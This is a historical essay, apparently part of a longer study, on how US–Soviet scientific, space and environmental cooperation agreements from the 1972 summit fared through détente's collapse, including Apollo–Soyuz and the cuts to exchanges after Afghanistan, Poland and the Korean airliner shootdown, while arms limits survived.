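A smaller project studied aerosols, tiny airborne particles that can affect the climate. From 1975, James Rosen and Norman Kjome of the University of Wyoming regularly spent a month or two with Soviet colleagues near Rylsk, a small town about 500 kilometers from Moscow. They launched balloons carrying light, inexpensive instruments the two Americans had designed. At first the team drove out to find the instruments after each flight, but curious villagers sometimes opened the boxes first and ruined the film inside, so the team began following the balloons by helicopter. The experiments continued until 1987, and a joint book in Russian presented the results in 1991.

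The group also helped put a new NASA ozone instrument on a Soviet weather satellite launched on 15 August 1991. NASA had been measuring the ozone layer from one of its own satellites since 1978, but that satellite had outlived its planned working life. The Soviet satellite followed a different orbit, so it could help fill gaps in the earlier measurements.

#### Disagreement about what the data meant

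Soviet and Western scientists shared data but still disagreed about the effects of global warming. Mikhail Budyko, the leading Soviet climatologist, predicted that it would benefit people, while Western scientists used much the same data to argue that it would do harm. *Modelling the future* (Doose, 2022) describes how Soviet climatologists and their government tried to win international acceptance for their own way of predicting the climate. American participants found the promotion of Soviet methods frustrating but had to put up with it because its main advocates ran the Soviet side of the program.

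The United States gained the pollen records and the satellite launch from the climate work, though later commentators have suggested that the work mostly helped the Soviet Union, because Soviet data were often hard to compare with American data and Soviet institutions were reluctant to share them. It is difficult to say which side gained more, since the Soviet scientists mainly wanted access to American computers, instruments and colleagues, while the Americans mainly wanted data and places to work.

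### Whether the environmental agreement was nearly dead

Train, who had helped launch the environmental agreement, came to think it had achieved very little. In a 2003 memoir, which Amramina quotes, he wrote that by the mid-1980s it was "still on the books but essentially moribund". He believed that only one of the eleven areas had produced anything useful for the United States. In his view, Soviet pollution control had remained primitive, and he recalled one Soviet official, Vladimir Kirillin, asserting that socialism "by definition cannot pollute". He also thought Soviet officials had mainly wanted American technology.

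Visitor numbers support Train's account. Across the whole agreement, they fell from 316 in 1977 to 67 in 1984, after the United States had cut back scientific contacts over Afghanistan. Doose applied these figures to the climate group alone, but Amramina points out that no single group exchanged more than about 40 people in a year. This makes the decline more significant, because it affected the entire program.

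Yet Amramina found that scientists in several groups were still working together productively in the 1980s. The Soviet volume on past climates came out in 1984, the year the number of visitors fell to 67. American and Soviet botanists continued their expeditions, and the balloon flights at Rylsk continued for three more years.

These accounts are compatible because a program can lose most of its participants without losing its best projects. The groups on cities and marine pollution had produced little, so little was lost when they ended. The projects that survived needed only a few people on each side, who by then knew each other and could arrange much of the work themselves. Publications could also keep appearing for years after political support had faded, because results came long after the visits that led to them. The books of 1983 and 1984 depended on contacts that the scientists had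 made in 1976.

Train and the scientists also judged success differently. Train had hoped to influence Soviet environmental policy and obtain useful technology, so three good books about the ice age would not have been much of a success for him. The scientists cared about new data, joint publications and access to places where they had never been able to work.

Train was also badly placed to see what the scientists were doing. He had left the EPA to lead the World Wildlife Fund, and Amramina thinks he had probably lost touch with the program. He tried to revive the environmental dialogue during the Reagan administration and found no support, so he had good reason to think it was politically dead. But even officials still responsible for the agreement seem to have paid little attention to individual projects. In 1978 Wayland Swain, who led the American side of the water pollution work, complained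 that the commentary from Washington had been "largely less than useful" and had left him to make most of the decisions.

Amramina's evidence has the opposite weakness. People who enjoyed the work were probably more willing to talk about it, and their memories may have grown fonder with time. The interviews also cover the American side better, with twenty-three Americans and only eleven Russians, partly because several important Soviet participants had died and others were reluctant to speak. Some of the Russians had found working with Americans stressful, since they had to deal with the KGB and could lose permission to travel. Amramina also chose to study the climate and earthquake groups in detail, and they were among the most active of the eleven groups. But trip reports, joint papers and books from the time confirm that the work took place.

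Amramina accepts that Train may have been right about Soviet policy. The dissertation credits the agreement with raising environmental awareness in the Soviet Union, "at least among scientists", but does not show that it made the air or water there cleaner.

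## The Apollo–Soyuz flight and what followed it, 1970–1987

The joint space flight was the one technical project from the summit with a large budget of its own and a fixed launch date. An American Apollo spacecraft would dock with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews would visit each other.

The original proposal, which NASA, the American space agency, made in 1970, was more modest. Both countries would use the same docking mechanism on their future spacecraft, so that either could rescue the other's crews. That October a NASA team went to Moscow to discuss it. Its leader, Robert Gilruth, recalled in an interview that the CIA and the Pentagon had told him to expect little and that the Soviets "would break our hearts". Ellis, who quotes the interview in a University of Southampton thesis, writes that the hosts pleasantly surprised the team.

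In January 1971 George Low, NASA's acting head, privately suggested to the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they adapt existing spacecraft for a joint flight instead of waiting for new ones. Kissinger had told him to propose an early flight. According to Morgan's NASA chronology, *Competition, Cooperation, and Compromise*, Nixon and Kissinger wanted a highly visible demonstration of détente. NASA wanted work for its staff, since it had no other crewed flight planned between 1974 and the first test of the Space Shuttle. Soviet motives are less clear. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 study for Congress, reports that some observers pointed to Soviet docking failures in the late 1960s and others to the prestige of a joint flight.

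Apollo was originally going to dock with a Salyut, a Soviet space station. In April 1972 Soviet officials substituted a Soyuz, saying that adding a second docking port to Salyut would be difficult and expensive. Low suspected that they were unwilling to commit a station when NASA had none to offer in return, though he thought the official reason was probably true.

The engineers had therefore settled the plan before the summit, but the diplomats left the formal text until the last week. According to Ezell and Ezell's *The Partnership* (1978), NASA's history of the project, a long Soviet draft reached Washington on Saturday 20 May, when Kissinger was already flying to Europe. Low revised it at the State Department until the middle of the night. He removed a section on communications satellites because private companies ran that business in the United States and NASA could not negotiate for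 them. On Tuesday he settled the last wording by telephone from San Diego. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement the next day.

### Where the money came from

GAO published NASA's estimate of the cost:

| Part of the project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Changes to the Apollo spacecraft | $55.8 million |
| Launch operations | $53.9 million |
| Docking module and docking system | $49.9 million |
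| Launch vehicle | $42.0 million |
| Flight support and operations | $35.4 million |
| Experiments | $13.0 million |
| **Total** | **$250.0 million** |

The estimate excluded an Apollo spacecraft and a Saturn rocket left over from the Moon program, together worth $100 million. NASA later put the direct cost at $214.2 million.

For the first two years NASA funded Apollo–Soyuz with money from Skylab, its space station program. The House and Senate space committees approved the transfers, but the full Congress did not vote on the project separately. GAO objected that the Soviet government could take two years of funding as a full commitment, which would make it awkward for Congress to stop. The project was also easier to fund because it served a domestic purpose. It provided about 4,400 jobs at its peak and kept skilled teams together until the Shuttle was ready, whereas no agency had a similar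 need for a study of river pollution.

The Soviet government did not publish its costs. It prepared two Soyuz spacecraft, one as a backup, and NASA argued that the backup balanced the American spending on the docking module. GAO replied that the Soviet Union could use the backup later, which it did in September 1976.

### Making two spacecraft fit

In earlier docking systems, one spacecraft usually carried a probe and the other a socket. The engineers wanted both halves to be alike, so that any spacecraft with the system could dock with any other. The American design had hydraulic shock absorbers and four guides to line up the two halves, while the Soviet design had gears and motors and three guides. The two sides compromised on shared specifications for the parts that had to meet, and each country then built its own equipment. They had to exchange design information, but neither had to hand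 over the full design of its spacecraft.

The crews also could not move directly between the two cabins, because the air in them differed in pressure and composition. NASA built a docking module about ten feet long, with a hatch at each end, where two people at a time could adjust. The Soviets changed the air in Soyuz to make the transfer easier.

GAO thought the project stayed on schedule partly because neither side could finish without the other. The project also had an adequate budget and a single clear goal. The partners approved agendas and minutes in writing and often settled problems in regular telephone calls. The National Science Foundation considered it unfair to compare the project with other agreements, because each government fully controlled its space program and ran it from a few places, while the science agreement involved universities and institutes across both countries.

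The astronauts and cosmonauts trained in both countries and studied each other's languages. This took so much work that when NASA planned a possible second flight, it allowed 20 months to train a new crew, including 500 hours of language lessons. In May 1975 senior American officials inspected the rocket and spacecraft at Baikonur, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan. According to NASA, they then signed a statement in Moscow that the mission was ready.

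Soviet officials were also unusually open about safety, explaining that three cosmonauts had died in 1971 because their cabin lost air. This did not reassure everyone in Washington. After another Soyuz failed to dock with a Salyut in August 1974, Senator William Proxmire called for a serious re-examination of the joint mission.

Apollo and Soyuz took off on 15 July 1975 and docked two days later. Apollo carried Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Donald Slayton, and Soyuz carried Alexei Leonov and Valeri Kubasov. Over two days the crews exchanged visits and carried out five joint experiments. Millions of people watched the meeting on television.

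### A rescue system for a retiring spacecraft

GAO doubted that the flight would do much for space rescue. Apollo would have only five 16-minute chances to launch toward Soyuz over five days. The Soviet Union would need about ten days to prepare a second rocket. The larger problem was that NASA was about to stop flying Apollo. The Shuttle would use the same latching system but a different docking module, which it would not normally carry. GAO concluded that the new rescue system would not be compatible with the Shuttle unless the Soviet Union adopted the American arrangements.

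NASA answered that astronauts could leave a damaged Shuttle in space suits, and that it could launch another Shuttle within 24 hours of attaching it to its booster. GAO pointed out that this made Soviet help seem even less necessary.

The demonstration flight displaced the longer-term work it was supposed to begin. In April 1973 Caldwell Johnson, who had designed the American docking mechanism, wrote that both countries had stopped discussing future spacecraft as soon as they agreed to test the docking system on existing ones. When NASA sent proposals for the future that October, Soviet officials promised an answer by June 1974, moved the date to September, and then postponed it indefinitely.

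NASA also considered repeating the flight in 1977 but did not go ahead. Portree (2023), in *Apollo-Soyuz II (1974)*, reports that a NASA study estimated the cost at $104.7 million, or $129.7 million with a backup spacecraft. The flight would also have occupied about 100 flight controllers, or three-quarters of those at the Houston center, just when NASA needed them to test the Shuttle.

### The Shuttle–Salyut plan

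A meeting between the Shuttle and a Salyut had a stronger scientific case. In October 1976 the two sides agreed to work toward a docking by 1981, but NASA would not sign anything before the presidential election. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy on 11 May 1977, under President Jimmy Carter. A week later the two governments renewed the 1972 space agreement for five years.

The American Shuttle could carry heavy equipment but stay in orbit for only about a week, while a Soviet Salyut could stay up for as long as two years. At technical talks that November, specialists considered three ways to use them together, according to NASA's *Summaries of Two U.S.-Soviet Meetings Issued* (1978). The spacecraft could fly separately while pointing their instruments together, dock for up to five days, or part after the Shuttle had delivered equipment that the Salyut would run for about half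 a year. Both sides were interested in five subjects, including radio astronomy and medicine. They planned three more meetings and hoped to have a recommended program by October 1978.

The plan stalled in Washington before then. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried about giving away technology, and the administration was increasingly concerned about Soviet human rights abuses. On 5 June 1978 NASA's head, Robert Frosch, wrote to the Soviet Academy that the issues were "far more complex than we had at first believed". Frosch defended the project to Brzezinski in July. On 7 September NASA sent its field centers a prepared statement saying that no further talks would take place until the government had finished a review, and that NASA could not predict when that would be.

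September 1978 is a better date for the decision that mattered than December 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and, by Morgan's dating, the project finally collapsed. By the time of the invasion, the review had spent a year considering the effects of abandoning the project and ways to withdraw from it, so the invasion can't explain the decision.

NASA's plans had also made the mission less likely. By August 1976 the Shuttle program was moving away from docking in favor of transferring astronauts in space suits or handling cargo with a robot arm. It had postponed its docking system to 1982 and later cancelled it.

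The Carter administration shelved the space mission nine months before it signed SALT II. Evidently the two governments could reach an arms agreement without another joint flight, and progress in the arms talks did not save the mission.

### Benefits and technology transfer

Critics called Apollo–Soyuz a "costly space circus" and a "250 million dollar handshake". They argued that the flight made the Soviet Union look like America's technological equal and gave the Soviets access to American methods. Former astronauts disagreed with each other in a public debate in December 1977. Walter Cunningham insisted that "we were had!", while Harrison Schmitt said that the United States had learned about the Soviet program without giving away anything important.

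The Office of Technology Assessment left open whether cooperation was worthwhile. Scientists at its workshop in May 1984 thought working with the Soviet Union could significantly increase the scientific return from American space exploration. They recommended starting with small, well-defined exchanges and keeping a large mission as a possible long-term goal. The office expected technology transfer to remain a worry at any scale, because officials would disagree about which knowledge was militarily sensitive and who should decide. It found no evidence that space cooperation had had far-reaching effects on foreign policy.

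The study also described how France had worked with the Soviet space program without dramatic interruptions during political crises. French officials restricted only technology with a direct military use and trusted special packaging to protect sensitive equipment. American officials defined the risk more broadly.

State Department papers from the early 1980s, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, suggest that the worries about low-level cooperation were exaggerated. One of them lists space among the few agreements whose benefits were "clearly in our favor". According to a report to Congress on all the technical agreements, intelligence reviews rarely found a risk of militarily significant transfer, and agencies cancelled or changed the projects that posed one. These papers cover a period of few exchanges, mostly in basic research, so they are weaker evidence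 about a crewed docking.

### Biosatellites and the agreement of 1987

Soviet satellites first carried American biology experiments in November 1975, four months after Apollo–Soyuz, and carried more in 1977 and 1979. The United States let the space agreement lapse in May 1982 as a sanction over martial law in Poland. On 14 December 1983 the Soviet Union nevertheless launched Cosmos 1514, which carried monkeys and four American medical research devices. The partners had planned the flight before the lapse, and arrangements between NASA and the Soviet Academy allowed it to go ahead.

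Some scientists found other ways to continue cooperating. A University of Chicago dust detector flew toward Halley's Comet on Soviet probes as part of a West German instrument package, although the Soviet government did not officially recognize an American role in the mission.

Reviving large projects was harder. In June 1984 President Ronald Reagan said the United States had proposed a simulated space rescue. Soviet officials had rejected or ignored two informal approaches that year, according to a magazine report that Morgan cites. In March 1985, after a Soviet guard killed an American officer in East Germany, Reagan cut a passage from a speech that would have invited the Soviet Union to take part in a joint crewed flight.

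Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a new space agreement in Moscow in April 1987. It named 16 projects and set up five working groups, on biology and medicine, the solar system, astronomy, the sun's effects on the earth, and earth science. The agreement revived the less conspicuous part of the program but, unlike the agreements of 1972 and 1977, did not mention a joint crewed flight.

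### A foundation or a handshake

Many people credit Apollo–Soyuz with lasting effects. Conover (2022), in *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces*, writes that it encouraged decades of collaboration, leading to the International Space Station. The docking hardware is the best evidence for this view. The United States stopped developing it in the late 1970s, but the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromiatnikov kept improving his version for a Soviet shuttle. NASA engineers went to Moscow to discuss the Russian mechanism in July 1992, and in 1995 an American Shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir. Some of the people also returned, including Stafford, the Apollo commander, who led a NASA advisory group on the Shuttle–Mir missions.

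Yet 20 years passed between the two dockings, and the first did not ensure that even its immediate follow-up went ahead. The idea of exchanging crews came up again in December 1989, when participants at a meeting of the biology and medicine working group set up under the 1987 agreement informally discussed flying Americans on Mir and Soviet cosmonauts on the Shuttle. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed to an exchange in July 1991.

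The partnership became much larger only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 NASA agreed to pay the Russian space agency $400 million for time on Mir, docking equipment and other services. The engineers' work in the 1970s had made a later docking easier, but the two governments went ahead because Russia had a working station and NASA was willing to pay to use it.

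## What happened to each agreement as relations broke down, 1974–1984

The Carter administration stopped planning the second joint space flight in 1978, before détente ended. By the start of 1984, four of the eleven technical agreements had lapsed, and activity under the other seven had fallen to a fraction of its former level. The ABM Treaty and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were still working.

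### Trade and Africa, 1974–1978

The first setback was in trade and came from Congress. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of a trade law that President Ford signed in January 1975, denied lower tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Soviet Jews. The Soviet government responded by rejecting the trade agreement it had negotiated in 1972. Soviet leaders lost one of the things they had most wanted from détente, but the technical agreements did not depend on tariffs, and Apollo and Soyuz docked six months later.

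Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped one side win a civil war in Angola in 1975 and 1976. Kissinger still went to Moscow in January 1976 to negotiate SALT II. In March the Ford administration showed its displeasure by postponing three cabinet-level meetings, on trade, energy and housing, but kept the agreements in place.

The Soviet Union then airlifted arms to Ethiopia for its war with Somalia in 1977 and 1978, while smallpox teams were searching the same region for the world's last natural cases. This time an arms negotiation suffered more than scientific cooperation did. The United States let talks on naval forces in the Indian Ocean lapse, and they never recovered.

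### The dissident trials of 1978

In 1978 Soviet courts tried several members of a group that monitored Soviet compliance with the human rights promises in the Helsinki Accords. They included the physicist Yuri Orlov, who had founded the group, and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who campaigned for Jewish emigration.

*US Government Initiatives on behalf of Human Rights in the USSR* (Tarnoff, 1980), prepared for the White House, lists the American responses. After Orlov's trial in May, the government cancelled visits by two exchange groups, and Brzezinski advised the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to call off a trip to the Soviet Union. In July Secretary of State Cyrus Vance cancelled two government missions, and Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, postponed a joint meeting on science and technology. Carter stopped a visit by housing officials and the sale of an American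 computer.

The State Department's document collection *July–December 1978* shows that Vance went ahead with his own meeting with Gromyko in Geneva on 12 and 13 July, while Shcharansky was on trial. According to Tarnoff's list, Vance also received Shcharansky's wife in his suite during that round of arms talks. The administration was willing to give up scientific visits in protest, but not the missile talks.

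Some American scientists wanted a strong response. At a conference in Utah, 27 heads and other members of computer science departments sent the president of the Soviet academy a telegram warning that the trial would "poison the atmosphere" for exchanges, JTA's *U.S. European Allies Urged to Protest Against the Soviet Trials* reported. But the U.S. government's measures were mild and mostly temporary. Press was in Moscow by February 1979 and raised human rights there.

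### Afghanistan

Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, recorded that the National Security Council decided on 2 January to keep SALT II on the Senate's calendar but not to seek a vote. The administration would say in public that the treaty mattered "irrespective of the tone of our relationship". Talks on a nuclear test ban would continue slowly, and talks on chemical and radiological weapons would go ahead because they were in the American interest. The council postponed a meeting on conventional arms sales.

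The same memorandum cancelled the next joint committee meetings on agriculture and health. It also indefinitely deferred shipment of a $10 million American component for an experimental Soviet power generator. This was the only active work under the energy agreement. Two days later, in *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter announced a delay to most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under consideration.

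Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library show that officials carried this out by cutting visits and keeping the agreements. They wrote that their measures were "against specific activities, not against the framework of the agreements themselves", so that the government could expand exchanges again or cut them further. In May 1980 the National Security Council approved the automatic renewal of the transportation agreement, although nobody was traveling under it.

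Exchanges in the first half of 1980 fell to a quarter of their level a year earlier, but agencies still listed 236 projects as active, having ended one and started none. Twenty-three of those projects were in energy, agriculture and transportation, where no one made a visit in either direction.

Officials reviewed each exchange separately and favored work of strong scientific interest to the United States or work that concerned human health and welfare. The health program lost its planning meeting and became less active, but officials still called it the most vigorous program "because of its humanitarian character". Officials had been less protective of health in 1978, when Brzezinski wanted Califano to stay home.

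Soviet officials and the US National Academy of Sciences also made cuts. In agriculture, the American side suggested planning a few small exchanges by letter, but Soviet officials refused to do anything without the high-level meeting that Washington had cancelled, and they stopped sending their regular farm statistics. In physics, the Academy suspended large meetings after Moscow sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile in January 1980, and the Soviet side then ended all physics work under the science and technology agreement. Sakharov's exile also led Representative George Brown to introduce a bill in Congress to limit exchanges. His remarks are reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980).

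Nixon had expected science to make arms control easier, but concern about weapons later helped the American and Soviet academies resume contact. In May 1980 the American academy set up a committee on international security and arms control. A Soviet academy paper from that December, published in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), reports that the American academy's foreign secretary saw disarmament talks as one way to restore the meetings his side had broken off.

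### Martial law in Poland

The Polish government declared martial law on 13 December 1981 to crush the independent trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed Moscow. In a statement on 29 December (Reagan Library, 1981), he suspended Soviet airline flights and licenses for high-technology exports. He also announced that the United States would not renew exchange agreements due to expire soon, including those on energy and on science and technology. Both lapsed in the summer of 1982, shortly after the space agreement.

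Renewal dates partly determined which agreements survived. The environmental agreement was due to renew automatically in May 1982, and the deadline for stopping that had passed about three weeks before martial law. On 15 December, two weeks before Reagan's sanctions, American officials had agreed to renew the ocean agreement. But the US government later extended the main health agreement and the artificial heart agreement to 1987 while letting the energy agreement lapse. The heart and energy agreements dated from the same summit, so timing can't explain why they were treated differently, and the difference seems to have been a deliberate choice.

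Reagan's administration also threatened the arms talks. According to *This Day In History*, it said in January 1982 that it would hold no further talks until repression in Poland eased. But new talks on long-range missiles opened that June, with martial law still in force, so the administration enforced linkage only on the cooperation agreements.

### The Korean airliner

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan suspended the extension of the transportation agreement for as long as the Soviets, in his words, "threaten the safety of civil aviation". His administration also cancelled a visit to the Soviet Union by the director of the National Institutes of Health.

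By choosing the transportation agreement for its response to the destruction of an airliner, Washington stopped joint work on air safety. All the exchanges under the agreement in the 1981 and 1982 fiscal years had been about civil aviation. American and Soviet engineers had agreed on a common signal for a new system that helps radar identify aircraft, and the Americans had successfully tested a Soviet device with it. They planned further joint tests in the Soviet Union. Soviet-bloc votes had also helped an American and Australian landing system become the international standard in 1979. The Department of Transportation considered the exchanges equally valuable to both countries and rated Moscow's air traffic control system more advanced than any in the United States.

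### What the participation figures show

State Department officials later compared American participation in 1982 with participation in 1979, which ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The table shows their percentages, the number of short visits in both directions in early 1980, and the status of each agreement in early 1984. All the figures come from one file in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

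| Agreement | American participation in 1982 as a share of 1979 | Short-term visitors, January–June 1980 | Status in early 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% | 2 | Renewed in 1983 |
| Health and artificial heart (two agreements) | 54% | 49 | In force to 1987 |
| Transportation | 50% | 0 | Ended in 1983 |
| Environment | 45% | 51 | In force to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21% | 0 | In force, almost inactive |
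| Science and technology | 11% | 21 | Lapsed in 1982 |
| World ocean | 5% | 30 | In force to December 1984 |
| Energy | 0% | 0 | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Space | Not given | 21 | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Housing | Not given | 9 | Renewed |

The eight percentages average about 33 percent, but the same officials put overall activity at less than 20 percent of the 1979 level. What the two figures measure differs in at least three ways.

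One is the date. The percentages are for 1982, while the overall figure is from after the airliner, when activity had fallen further.

The overall figure also counts only activity under the seven agreements still in force. A year earlier, a report to Congress had put activity under eight surviving agreements at roughly 20 percent of a 1979 level "when eleven agreements were in force". If officials used the same baseline again, they counted all activity under the lapsed agreements as lost.

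The last possible explanation is program size, though it probably isn't the main one. A plain average gives a small program as much weight as a large one. If one program falls from 100 participants to 10 and another from 4 to 3, the average of the two remaining percentages is 42.5, but the combined total has fallen to 12.5 percent of its original level. Atomic energy, which had the highest percentage, had only six projects in 1980. But weighting the eight percentages by each program's number of projects gives about 34 percent, almost the same as the plain average. Projects varied a lot in the number of people they involved, so reproducing the official figure would require a count of participants under each agreement in 1979.

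Counting people can also understate the value of the work. The ocean program had shrunk to 5 percent, but it had recently put 13 American scientists and their equipment on a Soviet polar ship bound for Antarctica. The ship time was worth about $1.25 million, while the American side spent roughly $80,000 on travel and shipping. Two Americans sent to collect wild forage plants under the agriculture agreement in August 1982 brought back more than 500 varieties for about $9,300.

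Health cooperation had achieved the most. American and Soviet doctors were following 1,648 heart patients to compare bypass surgery in the United States with intensive drug treatment in the Soviet Union. Cancer specialists from both countries designed an early trial of a platinum compound, now called carboplatin, and began testing it in parallel. Cancelling these continuing studies would have wasted years of data, so American officials had a practical as well as a humanitarian reason to spare them.

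Cooperation declined even under agreements that stayed in force. Because of the ban on high-level contacts, the environmental program could not get a new American co-chairman, and the EPA struggled to coordinate even routine business. Officials warned that existing health projects would finish within three years and that nothing would replace them without a decision from the administration. They wrote that they had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy".

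### SALT II without ratification

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the treaty limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with the limit falling to 2,250 in 1985. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*.

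Ratification of SALT II was already doubtful when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped it, so linkage alone does not explain the treaty's failure. Pulcini traces the loss of support for SALT to the months after the 1972 summit, when the Nixon administration asked Congress for money to build new long-range weapons. Supporters of arms control thought the limits too modest, while opponents of détente thought the whole idea was flawed.

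The two governments observed the limits anyway. The Federation of American Scientists records that Carter promised in 1980 to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed", but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it or the Interim Agreement, which had expired in 1977.

Reagan said publicly in a 1985 statement that mutual restraint would help the new missile talks (Reagan Library, 1985). An internal paper in the Reagan Library gives a more pragmatic reason for preserving some restraint. Without it, according to the paper, the United States would "take the blame", at home and among its allies, for destroying arms control, and Congress might then legislate limits of its own.

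Complying with SALT II required little sacrifice from the United States at first. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* pointed out that the country had added about 2,000 nuclear warheads since 1979 without reaching any of the treaty's limits. It would reach one only in 1985, when launching a new Trident submarine would mean retiring an older one. That June, Reagan decided to continue observing the limits, even though he had accused the Soviet Union of violating them. His decision is better evidence of commitment than the previous five years of compliance, because the limits had not yet forced the United States to retire any weapons.

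Reagan abandoned the limits in May 1986. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* sets out the criteria he had used to judge Soviet conduct: compliance with the arms agreements, the pace of the Soviet missile buildup, and seriousness in the current talks. This was linkage too, but within arms control, and cooperation on medicine or the environment was not among the criteria.

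### Negotiations, complaints and naval meetings

Talks on new limits were more fragile than the limits already in place. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of negotiations on medium-range missiles in Europe because the first new American missiles were arriving there. In December the Soviet side declined to set a date for resuming the talks on long-range missiles. For more than a year the two governments held no nuclear arms negotiations, while small numbers of scientists continued to exchange visits. This counts against the idea that arms control and technical cooperation rose and fell together, since neither the cause of the walkout nor its remedy had anything to do with science.

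The Standing Consultative Commission continued after the walkout. In July 1986, American officials were preparing for a session in Geneva where Soviet delegates could question them about Reagan's decision to drop the SALT limits, according to a statement published by The American Presidency Project.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement faced a harder test in the spring of 1980. The USS *Harlan County*, an American landing ship, was watching Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days in April, and reported two more incidents before the end of the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought about moving it to a neutral city because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

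A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded them not to postpone the review. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, he argued that the Soviet side might treat a postponement as a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement. He also said that the United States was supposed to raise violations at the review, so skipping it would mean giving up the remedy just when it was needed.

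The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish trips outside the city. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The next year, the Americans took the Soviet delegation to the Smithsonian museums and a garden center in Virginia. Earlier delegations had toured New York and Newport. But the talks were cordial. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the US Navy had changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers.

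After the Korean airliner went down, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the American commander in the Pacific, said that the United States invoked the agreement and told the Soviets to "cut it out", and that they did (quoted in Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). American officers found their counterparts very conciliatory at the 1984 review. One thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Prestige may have protected the agreement on the Soviet side, but most of the evidence comes from American officers who were proud of the agreement.

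The agreements of May 1972 had therefore fared as follows by the end of 1984.

| Agreement | Position at the end of 1984 |
|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | In force |
| Interim Agreement | Expired in 1977; both governments still promised to observe it |
| Incidents at Sea | In force, with yearly reviews |
| Environment | In force, much reduced |
| Health | In force, reduced |
| Space | Lapsed |
| Science and technology | Lapsed |

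### Did technical ties restrain Moscow?

This history counts against Nixon's theory. Technical exchanges were active in 1979, and the joint committee on the environment held what American officials called a successful meeting that December, the same month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Soviet leaders could expect some reaction, because Carter had cut exchanges over the trials in 1978. The likely loss of exchanges, if they considered it, did not stop them from invading.

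A defender of the theory could reply that we cannot know how many adventures Soviet leaders decided against. The State Department's report on early 1980 does show that the exchanges mattered to many Soviet scientists, who were dismayed by the cuts partly because trips abroad were a reward for the best of them. American participants in the housing, environmental and ocean programs noticed better cooperation in some fields, which officials saw as a possible incentive for the Americans to stay. Soviet institutes may well have cooperated more for fear of losing American partners, but they did not decide whether to invade Afghanistan. The same report found no evidence that the cuts had seriously slowed Soviet science.

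### Why exchanges were easy to cut

An American president could cancel technical exchanges quickly and with little effect on voters. The grain trade is a useful comparison. Carter restricted grain sales over Afghanistan, and Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981 as a sign of good faith, according to the State Department's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*. When Reagan punished Moscow over Poland eight months later, he let three science agreements lapse and postponed talks on a new long-term grain agreement, but he did not bring back the embargo. American farmers had far more political weight than the few hundred specialists who used the science agreements.

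Besides the exchanges, Carter chose other easy targets, restricting Soviet fishing, airline flights, visas and consulates. Cutting exchanges also did some harm. Intelligence analysts thought both sides had probably lost technically when the power generator project stopped, and one noted that the United States had lost a regular source of information on Soviet work. Officials and members of Congress misunderstood the policy and withdrew housing department money even for exchanges that the government wanted to keep.

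The clearest example of American benefit came from a joint project on polymer concretes under the science and technology agreement. An American participant learned enough to win a contract for building bases for the MX, a new American nuclear missile, so peaceful cooperation helped the arms race in a small way.

### Why existing arms limits lasted

The arms agreements survived mainly because each government still wanted the other to be bound. A country that gave up the limits would free its rival to build more, while cancelling a cancer symposium carried no comparable danger. The naval agreement survived for a similar reason, since both fleets had ships that might collide. These reasons held whether or not relations were friendly, and Cifrino's argument suggests they could be stronger when relations were bad.

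This explains the survival of existing limits better than it explains the failure to agree on new ones. Between June 1979 and the end of 1984, the two governments signed no new treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Linkage had an effect here, because the invasion made it impossible for Carter to ask the Senate for a vote on SALT II. But the two kinds of agreement were judged separately, even though they had been signed together. Nobody in the surviving papers defends SALT II or the naval reviews by arguing that they were part of a wider program of cooperation.

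### Leverage or hostage-taking

Officials had a reasonable case for cutting the exchanges. Cooperation gave Soviet science international prestige, and continuing it unchanged after an invasion would have suggested that the invasion mattered little. By cutting visits but keeping the agreements, Washington could show disapproval and still reverse course later. Reagan made a similar claim for the Polish sanctions, saying he hoped to put "powerful doubts" in the minds of Soviet and Polish leaders (Reagan Library, 1981).

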